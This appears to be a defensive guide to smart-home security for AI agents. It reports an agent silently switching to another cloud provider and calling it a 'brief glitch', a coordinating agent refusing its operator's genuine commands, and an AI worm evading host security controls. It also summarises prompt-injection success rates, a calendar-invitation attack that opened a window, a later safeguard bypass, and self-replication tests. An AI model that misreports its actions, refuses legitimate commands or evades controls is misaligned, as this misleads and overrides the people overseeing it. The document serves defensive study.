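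The researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. They estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The projection is shaky at such low false-alarm rates because the experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions in total, too few to reliably measure a rate of one in 10,000.

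The attack also needs a classifier trained for a particular topic and model, and the researchers tested only one topic, with each question sent on its own. A planner's prompts contain a lot of changing household data, which might make the topic harder to detect. Later work goes beyond detecting topics. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to recover whole conversations from streamed traffic, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tries to identify the task a group of AI agents is working on, even when the observer sees only some of the agents' traffic.

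McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding to the packets, sending several words at a time, and inserting dummy packets. Each fix made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Providers they contacted introduced initial countermeasures. A household can't easily check whether its own provider did so, or how well the countermeasures work.

The family could turn off streaming where its software allows this, which would hide the pattern in which the answer arrives but not its total length. Replies would also be slower. In Home Assistant's own test with a long story, its cloud speech service began to speak after 0.51 seconds with streaming and 6.62 seconds without. The difference should be much smaller for a short confirmation that the lights are off.

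A week without cloud requests is enough to suggest that a house is empty, so detecting, one of the threat types in LINDDUN, doesn't require a classifier. A local model doesn't produce this traffic.

### Three machines in a working home

Zhan and colleagues at Imperial College London and ByteDance provide the most direct evidence about switching between models. Their OpenClaw agents ran on three machines and controlled five lights, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone.

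| Machine | Job | Model its agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Mac mini | Ran the message broker and coordinated the other agents | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Android phone | Mobile agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Intel mini-PC | Connected the broker to Home Assistant | GPT-5.2 |

The agents sent each other messages through the broker, over a private encrypted network. When the researchers checked 100 ordinary commands, every one included its sender, time and reason. But the broker also accepted all four kinds of bad message they sent: one without a sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an old command, and a command published directly to a safety topic. An attacker would need the broker's login to send these, but any compromised agent would already have it.

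As a side effect of these tests, the coordinating agent began to treat all messages from the broker as suspicious and refused the operator's real commands until a person confirmed them through Telegram. An attacker could therefore disable such a system by sending obviously fake messages. In another failure, the agents copied shared information into their messages and the copies became inconsistent. One agent took part in an experiment through the broker while its own Telegram session had no record of it.

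Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands to a light, from when an agent published each command to when Home Assistant confirmed the device's new state. The average was 117 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 152. They conclude that a safety monitor could intercept a command to a door lock, which takes about 500 milliseconds to move, but the test home had no lock. The monitor would also have to recognise the bad command and send another that the lock obeys while it is still moving. A policy check that runs before the hub sends the command doesn't have to act within that time.

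When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent took 35.7 seconds to reach the broker by another route, a USB connection meant for developers. During that time nobody could command or monitor the agent, and any record of its last action stayed on the phone. Nearly all of the delay came from the network software, since reconnecting to the broker took only 9 milliseconds in a separate test. The researchers expect a phone that switches to a mobile network to recover sooner. In the example house, the planner and the hub share the mini-PC, so this delay wouldn't occur between them.

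### The switch that nobody saw

Zhan and colleagues then sent the phone's agent 109 KB of sensor data, more than its model could take in. The model returned an error, and the agent's software passed the request to Anthropic's cloud service without notifying the user. The messages through the broker looked normal, and the agent described the event only as a "brief glitch".

The researchers found the switch because they were recording the network traffic. The phone made no requests for the address of Anthropic's service before the test and ten during it.

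The paper describes this as a move from a local model to the cloud, but its equipment description lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as the phone's model, and that runs on Google's computers. Either the phone also had a local model that the paper doesn't name, or the data went from one cloud provider to another. A switch between cloud providers matters to a household too. If a family has accepted Google's terms, an unannounced switch to Anthropic sends their calendar to a company whose terms they have never read.

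An outsider might also be able to cause the switch in the example house. A stranger who emails a very long message could make the local model fail, and the planner might then send the message, the family's calendar and the list of devices to the cloud provider. The stranger wouldn't receive the data, but the household would lose the privacy it chose a local model to protect.

### Does architecture matter more than the model?

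Zhan and colleagues conclude that where agents run and how they communicate affect security more than any protection in the model or its instructions. Their strongest evidence is a ten-minute session in which the devices and agents exchanged 280 messages and commands and sent nothing outside the private network. Ten comparable operations through OpenAI's cloud interface sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses.

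The comparison can't support such a broad claim. The "local" system used cloud models in normal operation, and the paper says that requests to those models travelled over the internet. The zero therefore counts only messages between agents and devices and leaves out the text sent to the models. The two workloads also differed, which the researchers acknowledge by calling the comparison directional. The discussion section also gives 65 KB as the amount a cloud agent sends in each planning cycle, but in the results that figure is the total for all ten operations.

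More fundamentally, the study excluded prompt injection from its threat model and tested no protections inside the models, so it can't show that architecture matters more than those protections. Even a planner that runs entirely at home can unlock the front door if a stranger's invitation contains injected instructions.

No improvement to a model would have made the broker reject a forged message or made the system report the fallback, because ordinary software controls both. Where the model runs largely determines who receives the family's data. What a stranger can make the planner do depends on how well the model resists manipulation, which tools it has and what the policy check blocks.

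### The case for each

A local model keeps requests at home as long as nothing switches them elsewhere, and it works when the internet connection fails. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes central cloud servers as a single point of failure for smart homes. Besides an outage, a household can lose a cloud model because a payment fails or because the provider suspends the account or withdraws the model. In *INFUSE*, a study of prompt injection, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) have no baseline results for Claude 3 Haiku because it was retired before they could run those tests. A model file on the mini-PC keeps working whatever its publisher does. If the family's planner, email and calendar all depend on one cloud account, a suspension would take away all three.

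Local models can also be good enough at handling device requests. Kasnesis and colleagues tested seven local and two cloud models on 116 requests from a real house and a real office. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every requested action and no others.

| Model | Where it ran | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | Local | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Local | 50.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Local | 56.0% |
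| Gemma 4 12B | Local | 95.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cloud | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Cloud | 99.1% |

They then ran the whole system in one installation and had a person judge the results. It handled 24 of 26 direct requests correctly when it used only local models, and 25 when every request went to the cloud. In response to a more complicated request, to turn on the living room lights when the living room door opened, the cloud version mistakenly switched on every light in the house. The local versions correctly replied that the door had no sensor.

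The example house may not get results like these from its mini-PC. The local models ran on a specialised computer with 128 GB of memory, and the smaller ones still made many errors. Gemma 4 E2B operated something in 87.2% of cases where the requested device didn't exist, while Qwen3.5 4B did nothing for 72.7% of requests it should have carried out. Across all the models, 76% of the commands sent in response to impossible requests named a real device that wasn't the one requested, so a check that the device exists would have let them through.

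One advantage of cloud models is that the provider maintains them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that nobody centrally monitors locally run models or can patch them quickly. A provider that discovers a new attack can change its model or filters for every customer the same day, while the family's local model stays the same until an adult replaces the file. But the provider can also change the cloud model's behaviour without the family noticing.

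Cloud models can take in longer inputs and do harder work. In the study by Kasnesis and colleagues, the best all-round local model was clearly worse than the cloud models at only one of five jobs, writing code for new automations. It got 80% of those tasks right, compared with 94% and 100% for the cloud models. The cloud also costs less at the start. A user in the forum thread paid about $20 a month for a cloud model and estimated that a computer able to run a good model at home would cost $500 to $1,500.

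### Which models resist injection better

The measurements from 2026 don't show a simple division between local and cloud models in how well they resist injected instructions. If cloud models were much better at this, a family might reasonably give up some privacy for a safer front door.

Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models computer tasks such as fixing programs and organising files, with malicious instructions hidden in the material. The table shows how often attacks on some of these models succeeded, as judged by another model.

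| Model | Where a household would run it | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Local | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Local | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Local | 18.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Local, on costly hardware | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Local, on costly hardware | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cloud | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Cloud | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Cloud | 41.9% |

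The model with 4 billion parameters resisted injected instructions better than GPT-5, which often treated them as a necessary part of the task and carried them out along with the user's request. *Silent Egress* (2026) predicts this kind of result, arguing that a model that follows instructions and uses tools more reliably may also follow an attacker's instructions more reliably, though it didn't test large commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of resistance.

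Other tests also show large differences between models that a well-equipped household could run. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against models without added defences. On the AgentDojo tests, the rates were 39.5% for Gemma-4-12B, 11.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and 5.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. On the InjecAgent tests, the order of Gemma and Nemotron reversed, with rates of 1.0% and 26.7%, so a household that chose its model from one published score could easily choose the wrong one.

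A larger model is not necessarily better at resisting injected instructions. *RIPA* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed every kind of injected instruction in every run, while one with 8 billion resisted the most direct kind.

Some evidence still favours the better cloud models. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a cloud model, and found the cloud model more robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 large models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 13 was small enough for a mini-PC, so the results show how much cloud models differ from each other, not how they compare with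 local ones. The adaptive attacks by Kurakin and colleagues showed the widest gap, with Gemini 4 Argon far more robust than three open models, but all three are probably too large for the hardware in the family's cupboard.

The best cloud models therefore probably resist injection better than anything the mini-PC can run, but a cheap cloud model may be worse than a good local one. None of these tests used a household's own planner, messages and devices. Even a 0.5% attack success rate would be too high for a front-door lock if a stranger could send hundreds of messages, so the lock's policy should stay the same whichever model writes the tool call.

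### A routing rule for the example house

If the system switches to a cloud model whenever the local model is busy, it ignores what the request contains. The family's rule should consider the data first. Kasnesis and colleagues assign models by type of job. Their software knows the type before it calls a model, so no model has to decide where to send the request. The family can also assign models this way, based on the data and tools each job needs.

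| Job | May it go to the cloud? | If the local model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that the hub can match itself | No | They still work, because they need no model |
| Other requests that use devices or their states | No | The planner says it is unavailable; residents use matched commands, the app or a switch |
| Questions about email or the calendar | No | An adult opens the mail or calendar directly |
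| Camera images and sound recordings | No | The camera keeps recording, but nothing describes the pictures |
| General questions, such as how long to boil an egg | Yes, without household data | No change |
| Help with writing an automation | Yes, after an adult has checked the text and replaced names | No change |

General questions must start a new conversation, with no device list, saved notes or history. Otherwise a question about eggs could also send the morning's calendar to the cloud provider. An adult has to choose this kind of conversation, on a phone or with a separate wake word, because the planner could misjudge whether a question is general. Once a conversation contains household data, it stays local until it ends.

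"Fails" has to cover every reason for switching, such as a crash, a long queue or an input that is too large. If a message is too long, the software should stop, identify the message and let an adult pick the part that matters. It should never switch to a larger model elsewhere.

This makes the planner less reliable. If the local model crashes while the adult in the hall is saying, "I'm leaving, lock up and turn the heating down," the planner can't process the request. The family can prepare for this by giving its "leaving" script a fixed phrase that the hub matches without a model. For rarer cases, an adult signed in on a phone could approve a single cloud request after seeing the provider's name and the exact text to be sent. The satellite shouldn't offer this choice, since it can't identify who is answering.

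Zhan and colleagues suggest either blocking the fallback for sensitive data or logging each crossing. The family can do both. One small program on the mini-PC should hold the provider's key, apply the table, and log the time, provider, kind of data and reason for each cloud request. A firewall should stop the planner and its add-ons from reaching any provider directly, because a "local only" setting in the planner may not cover an add-on with its own key.

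The adults should test the rule after every major update. They can stop the local model and ask about tomorrow's calendar, then restart the model and send themselves an email far too long for it to process. Each time, the planner should report that it can't answer, and the firewall's log should show no connection to a provider. If a connection appears, the log will show which program made it.

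## The home network, the hub and the devices

A local model keeps the family's requests in the house, but the hub still has to send commands to the smart lock and receive its status reports. Another device may forge or replay a command, and a false report can lead the planner to take the wrong action.

### How devices recognise a sender

The lock in the example house gets its commands over Wi-Fi, through the message broker. Other homes use Zigbee or Thread, low-power radio networks whose members relay each other's messages. Matter is a shared set of commands and security rules that runs over Wi-Fi, Thread or a cable. Some of these systems require a sender to prove only that it belongs to the network, while others also require it to prove which device it is.

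| System | What a sender proves | How it protects messages | What a hijacked member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | It knows the household's password | Encrypts the radio link between each device and the router | Contact the other devices and try their known weaknesses |
| Zigbee | It holds a key that all members share | Encrypts and numbers messages, so that receivers can reject repeats | Read other members' traffic and send commands in their name |
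| Thread | It holds a key that all members share | As Zigbee, but leaves the security of commands to another system, usually Matter | Disrupt the network, but not read or forge Matter commands |
| Matter | Which device or controller it is | Encrypts and numbers messages all the way from sender to receiver | Use the rights that other devices have given it |
| MQTT | Whatever the broker asks for, which may be nothing | Not at all, unless the household adds encryption | Anything the broker allows |

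Zigbee is most exposed when a new device joins, because the hub then sends the device the network's shared key. Many products protect that key with a publicly known default key, so someone near the house with a radio receiver could obtain the shared key. The family should allow joining only for the minute it takes to add a device, and use the code printed on the device if the hub and the device both support it. Zigbee also allows separate keys for pairs of devices, which would be better for a lock, but a lot of home equipment relies on the shared key.

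A Matter controller first checks a certificate from the device's maker, then issues the device a second certificate for this household. Each device keeps a list of which other devices may access it and what each may do. If the lock's list contains only the hub, the lock rejects commands from a hijacked bulb even though the bulb's certificate is genuine. The hub is on every device's list, so Matter doesn't protect the devices from a hijacked hub.

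### Protecting one "unlock" message

Suppose someone has hijacked the hall motion sensor, and the broker accepts connections from any program on the Wi-Fi. The sensor publishes "unlock" to the lock's topic and the door unlocks. MQTT doesn't pass on the sender's identity, so the lock can't check whether the command came from a sensor. The table adds one protection at a time.

| Protection added | What it prevents | What is still possible |
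|---|---|---|
| A separate login for each device | The sensor connecting as the hub | The sensor sends "unlock" under its own login |
| Topic permissions | The sensor publishing to the lock's topic | Someone who controls the broker sends "unlock" |
| Signature | Anyone without the hub's key writing a valid command | Someone records a genuine command and sends it again |
| Replay protection | The lock obeying the recorded command | The planner asks the hub for a genuine command |

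The hub's message to the lock contains the command, the name of the door, the time, a serial number and a signature. The hub calculates the signature from the other four items and a private key. The lock checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single character of the message.

The lock also stores the highest serial number it has accepted. If that number is 4,812, the lock refuses message 4,812 when it arrives again. But an attacker who controls the broker could hold back message 4,813 and deliver it at two in the morning. Its number would still be new, so the lock must also refuse any message more than, say, ten seconds old, which requires an accurate clock.

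The family can set up logins and topic permissions on its broker in an evening. In the forged-message tests by Zhan and colleagues, these would have stopped a compromised device from posing as another or publishing to a safety topic. Few MQTT locks can check signatures, so the practical way to get the other two protections is to buy a lock that uses Matter, which has equivalents built in.

An MQTT sender can mark a message as "retained", and the broker then keeps it and delivers it to any device that subscribes later. A retained "unlock" command could open the door every time the lock reconnects after a power cut. Devices can use retained messages to report their state, but the hub should never send commands as retained messages.

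### The DJI Romo case

In February 2026 it became public that DJI had given owners of the Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera and a microphone, separate logins without topic permissions. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how software engineer Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller, used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated. DJI's servers then accepted his credentials for about 7,000 active devices in 24 countries, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's computer emergency team.

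DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's MQTT broker. Anyone who had logged in could subscribe with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for many topics, and receive the traffic of every device. That traffic included live camera pictures, sound, cleaning routes and floor plans. DJI's home batteries used the same servers and also appeared in the traffic.

DJI calls this a "backend validation issue" in *Security and Continuous Improvement* and says its own staff found it in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. The company says that it has fully resolved the issue and that its own investigation found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DroneXL dates the two repairs to 8 and 10 February and reports that at least one other vulnerability was still open on 17 February. The two accounts are compatible if DJI means only the broker fault.

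Nothing in the example house would have prevented this. A strong Wi-Fi password and encryption don't help when the vacuum sends its pictures to the maker as designed and the maker's server gives them to strangers. The family could have avoided the problem only by buying a vacuum without a camera or one that works without a cloud service. But DJI could fix its servers for everyone at once, without any action by the owners.

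DJI also says the Romo has certificates for two European security standards, ETSI EN 303 645 and EN 18031. Such a certificate doesn't prove that the maker's servers keep customers apart.

### When a device reports something false

A hijacked sensor could report 31 degrees in the child's bedroom on a January night. If an adult has asked the planner to keep the house comfortable, the planner would then turn the heating down. A classifier that looks for instructions would find none in the report. Checking the signature wouldn't help, because the sensor signs the false reading with its own genuine key.

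In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) studied how language models act on readings in a simulated home. They gave three older models (two versions of Vicuna, and Llama 2) the time, the indoor and outdoor temperature and humidity, and the state of the devices as text. The models then set seven devices, including a heater and a window. Separate software checked the results against ten rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together. The study was designed to find conflicts between household rules, so it doesn't measure how often a model notices a false reading. It does show how directly a model can turn a number in its context into a device setting.

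Models can also get an accurate reading wrong. Li and colleagues gave their models a sample answer, written by GPT-4, to imitate. In it, GPT-4 gave the room temperature as 0 degrees when explaining the heater setting and as 16 degrees when explaining the air conditioner.

A simpler attack is to put instructions in a device's name. A visitor's phone announces a name when it joins the Wi-Fi, and some hubs list every device on the network under the name it announces. Home Assistant can also add devices automatically when a description arrives on a particular MQTT topic, so any client allowed to publish there can create a device with any name. The broker should restrict that topic as tightly as the lock's topic.

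Kurakin and colleagues came closest to testing this with their adaptive attacks, which hid text in tool results and fooled even the most robust model in some scenarios. They didn't test device names separately. Names are usually short, so an attacker can fit less text in them, but the planner may read them with every request.

A camera image can mislead even if it contains no text. A hijacked camera might send yesterday's picture of an empty hall while someone is standing in it, or a person might hold up a photograph to a camera that is working properly. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested misjudged genuine household scenes, so a family has little reason to expect a model to detect a careful fake.

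The hub can catch some false reports before they reach the planner:

- It can reject impossible changes, such as a bedroom that warms from 19 to 31 degrees in a minute.
- It can compare two devices. If the lock reports that it is bolted and a separate sensor shows the door open, the planner should receive "unknown" and an adult should receive a message.
- It can pass on numbers only as numbers, and use names that an adult typed.

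A patient attacker can still raise the false temperature slowly. The boiler's own frost protection therefore has to work from its own sensor.

### Dividing the network

Many routers can run several separate networks and use a firewall to control connections between them. The family could have one network for its phones and computers, one for the mini-PC, one for the devices and one for guests. The table lists the connections that a device may start, and the router blocks all others.

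| Device | May connect to |
|---|---|
| Adults' phones, laptop, child's tablet | The hub's login page and the internet |
| Voice satellite | The speech program on the mini-PC |
| Lock, thermostat, boiler switch, lights, motion sensors | The message broker on the mini-PC |
| Camera | Nothing; the hub connects to it to fetch pictures |
| Vacuum | Its maker's cloud |
| Cleaner's phone | The internet |
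| Mini-PC | The camera, and a list of outside addresses for updates, email, the calendar, the vacuum's maker and the cloud provider |

A hijacked vacuum then can't scan the laptop for weaknesses or connect to the broker. But traffic between two devices on the same network doesn't pass through the firewall, so the family also has to turn on the router's client isolation, which stops Wi-Fi devices from contacting each other directly. On a simpler router, moving the vacuum and the cleaner's phone to the guest network takes a few minutes and gives much of the benefit.

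Putting devices on separate networks will stop some features from working. Phones find speakers and televisions by sending an announcement to the whole local network, and routers don't normally forward it to other networks. A phone therefore can't find a television on another network, and casting a film to it fails. The hub may fail to find new devices for the same reason, and Matter depends on similar announcements. Some routers can repeat these announcements between chosen networks. This restores discovery, but it also reveals what is on one network to devices on the other, and casting still needs a firewall rule for the connection that follows.

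Blocking a lock's internet access also blocks its security updates. The family can let the lock reach only the manufacturer's update address, or open the connection once a month to check for a new version. The lock may also lose its source of the correct time. The ten-second limit on commands depends on that time, so the mini-PC should supply it.

Network separation can't stop a command that the hub sends. If a stranger's invitation leads the planner to unlock the door, the command travels over a connection that the family allowed because the lock needs it, so only the policy check can block it. The firewall also has no effect on Zigbee, Thread or Bluetooth messages that pass directly between devices.

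### Reaching the house from outside

An adult at work may want to check the camera or turn up the heating at home. The riskiest way to allow this is to open a port on the router, which exposes the hub's login page to the internet. A stranger can then get in with a reused password or through a flaw in that page.

A virtual private network (VPN) creates an encrypted connection from the adult's phone to the house. With a modern VPN such as WireGuard, the router doesn't respond to anyone without a valid key, so a stranger who scans the address finds no login page to attack. The family should limit the VPN to the hub's login page. Otherwise an infected laptop connected from a café has the same access to the devices as a laptop in the living room.

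The front-door policy requires the adult's phone to be at home. If the hub decides this by checking whether the phone is on the home network, a phone connected through the VPN may count as at home while its owner is in another city. The hub therefore has to treat VPN connections as outside the house.

A relay service works without an open port because the hub makes an outgoing connection to a company's server, and the adult's phone connects to the same server. The company could read the traffic if the encryption ends at its server instead of running all the way to the hub, so the family should find out which is the case. A relay may also leave the login page on a public address, so the accounts need strong passwords and a second login step.

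A family that connects Claude to the hub can't rely on a VPN alone, because Claude's requests come from the cloud and the hub needs a public address to receive them. The family has to decide whether the convenience of using Claude this way is worth exposing the hub to the internet. It should also turn off UPnP, a router feature that lets any device in the house open a port without approval.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

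A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploited. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it finds. They withheld the details that would help someone recreate it.

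The paper describes 15 seven-day tests of a self-copying program in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, the program identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper also reports that the program took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. Dividing by the 33 machines gives 70%.

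The conditions favoured the worm because every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, had no antivirus software or active firewall, and could reach every other machine. The worm still took about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies of the worm kept attacking.

Patching known flaws may protect less against such a worm than it used to. Three further machines had vulnerabilities published only after the model was trained. When the worm's software gave the model the published descriptions, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded. The model itself never changed in these tests, although Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes the view that an AI-powered worm "can learn". The worm's copies instead shared stolen passwords and looked up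 new information.

The worm's model ran on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, far more than the family's mini-PC has. A captured camera or light could only serve as a stepping stone, sending its queries to a more powerful infected computer. In the main tests, a shared pool of processors ran the model. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

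*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the study by Guan and colleagues stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers gave their worm no means of concealment. The paper adds that dividing the network, isolating infected machines, revoking credentials and installing updates all still interrupt the spread. Guan and colleagues agree about dividing the network and call their own undivided network a worst case, but they didn't measure how much dividing it would slow the worm.

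The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on its host machine. The researchers had expected that software on an infected machine might fail, so they enforced containment from outside it. The family's firewall likewise belongs on the router, because anyone who takes over the mini-PC can turn off a firewall running there.

### Small models on cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 12 October 2026) argues that small models may be months away from becoming worms that copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, without needing a powerful computer. Nobody could shut down such a worm from a central point, though it might take days to double in number. Zhou and Freeman say that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps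 separately but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they could manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026.

The evidence comes from three tests, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes in detail.

| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model with about 26 billion parameters, split across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each | It ran, at 0.39 tokens per second | Whether anything so slow could carry out an attack |
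| A model with 9 billion parameters, told to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware | It succeeded on 8 of 9 types | Breaking into the hardware |
| GLM-5.2, told to spread through eight simulated Android devices | It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other | Whether a small model could do the same |

At 0.39 tokens per second, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes.

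The third test is the closest to a worm, but GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, from which it installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without help. Breaking in was easy because the researchers had left the devices without password protection, as Scripps News reports in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The tests demonstrated most of the parts of such a worm, but no small model carried out all the steps by itself.

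Outside experts broadly agree that AI models will self-replicate, but they dispute the details. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, says he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied the Mirai network of hijacked cameras and routers, expects self-replicating models to appear but calls Anthropic's framing "somewhat of a misnomer". Mirai had already spread across many kinds of device in 2016. He thinks AI would mainly automate the work people had to do for each new kind, and that Anthropic didn't demonstrate this convincingly.

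Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody has independently verified the work. He considers people who use AI to improve their attacks the larger threat currently. Nicolas Papernot, who worked on the earlier worm study, says in Vennavally-Rao's *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (2026) that the new result is splitting one model across several cheap devices.

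The precautions for a household are the same whether the estimate is right or a year too early. Hijacked TV boxes are already common. Scripps News reports that a network called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes, without using a language model. The family should avoid such boxes or put them on the guest network. A worm that carries a model also has to send several gigabytes to each new device. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* lists this transfer among the signs defenders could notice. If the router can send alerts about unusual traffic, a four-gigabyte download by a light bulb should trigger one.

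### What device makers must do

The security researcher Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that often the only way to "patch" a home router is to buy a new one. European law is starting to put more of this burden on manufacturers.

| Rules | In force since or from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a published minimum period for security updates |
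| EU radio equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected radio devices must not harm networks and must protect personal data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and give more detail within 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, no known exploitable flaws at sale, and free security updates throughout the support period |

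The reporting duty already covers products that makers sold before the Act's main duties begin. Those duties generally apply only to products that reach the market from December 2027, so a lock bought today may never have to meet them. The support period must be at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. Smart locks, security cameras and general home assistants are among the products that face a stricter assessment.

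The Act also covers a maker's online service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. A fault like the one in DJI's broker would therefore fall under the main duties from December 2027. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, so a family that installs a volunteer's plug-in for the hub can't expect the same support.

The UK rules set no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by publishing a short one, as long as buyers can see it. A front-door lock may stay in use for ten years or more. Before the family buys a lock, it should check when updates end and write that date next to the lock on its list of components.

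## Ranking the threats in one house

The family now has more protections to choose from than it has time to set up, so it has to decide which threats to deal with first. Nassi and colleagues ranked their 14 attacks on Gemini using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of cars. The method combines how much harm an attack would do with how easily someone could carry it out.

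### How the scoring works

The assessor rates an attack's impact on four scales, and the worst of the four ratings counts.

| Impact | Financial loss | Daily life | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight distress | Data that isn't sensitive |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Some effort to reverse | Serious distress, or lights going off | The user's town or neighbourhood |
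| Severe | Under $10,000 | Great effort to reverse | A change to the home that could lead to worse, such as an open window | Important information, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | Danger to life | Emails, passwords, live video or sound |

Likelihood is the mean of six scores from 0 to 3. A high score means that the factor is little obstacle to the attacker.

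| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Server or graphics processor | Cluster of graphics processors | Tools that only a few groups own |
| Expertise | Layman | Computing graduate | Expert with a doctorate | Several experts |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge needed | Nothing private | Email address | Password | How the assistant works inside |
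| Preparation | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| Victim's part | None | Something routine | Something unusual | A lot, such as supplying information |

The assessor then finds the risk in a matrix. A fifth impact rating, "negligible", never produces more than a low risk.

| Mean score | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 3.0, very likely | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
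| 1.8 to under 2.4, likely | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| 1.2 to under 1.8, moderately likely | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.6 to under 1.2, unlikely | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Under 0.6, very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

### The window that opened

In one of the attacks, a calendar invitation made Gemini open a window. Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in. The overall rating rose to critical only because of the privacy impact, since someone could photograph the resident at home through the open window.

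They scored the likelihood twice, with and without protections such as isolating the agents from each other, checking their inputs and outputs with fixed rules, and asking the user to confirm actions that involved outside data.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | 3 | 0 |
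| Victim's part | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, very likely | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17, unlikely |
| Risk | Critical | Medium |

The second column is an estimate, because Nassi and colleagues didn't build the protected system and attack it. They reasoned that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors, detailed knowledge of the protections and several months.

The estimate is also only just below the limit of 1.2. One more point on any factor raises the mean to 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, and returns the risk to high. Judging that the attacker could prepare in under a month instead of under a year would be enough to add that point. The same six scores apply to every class of attack in the paper, so this change would return all six of its "medium" risks to high.

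SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), the account of the later bypass, gives some reason to doubt the estimate. Yair found by trial and error how to reach the windows, boiler and lights again, using Gemini's responses to work out how the safeguard behaved. The account mentions no cluster of processors. This wasn't a direct test of the estimate, because Google's safeguards were not exactly those in the paper. The estimate for preparation looks better, because Yair spent months on the work, according to Paganini's *Fake Context Alignment* (2026).

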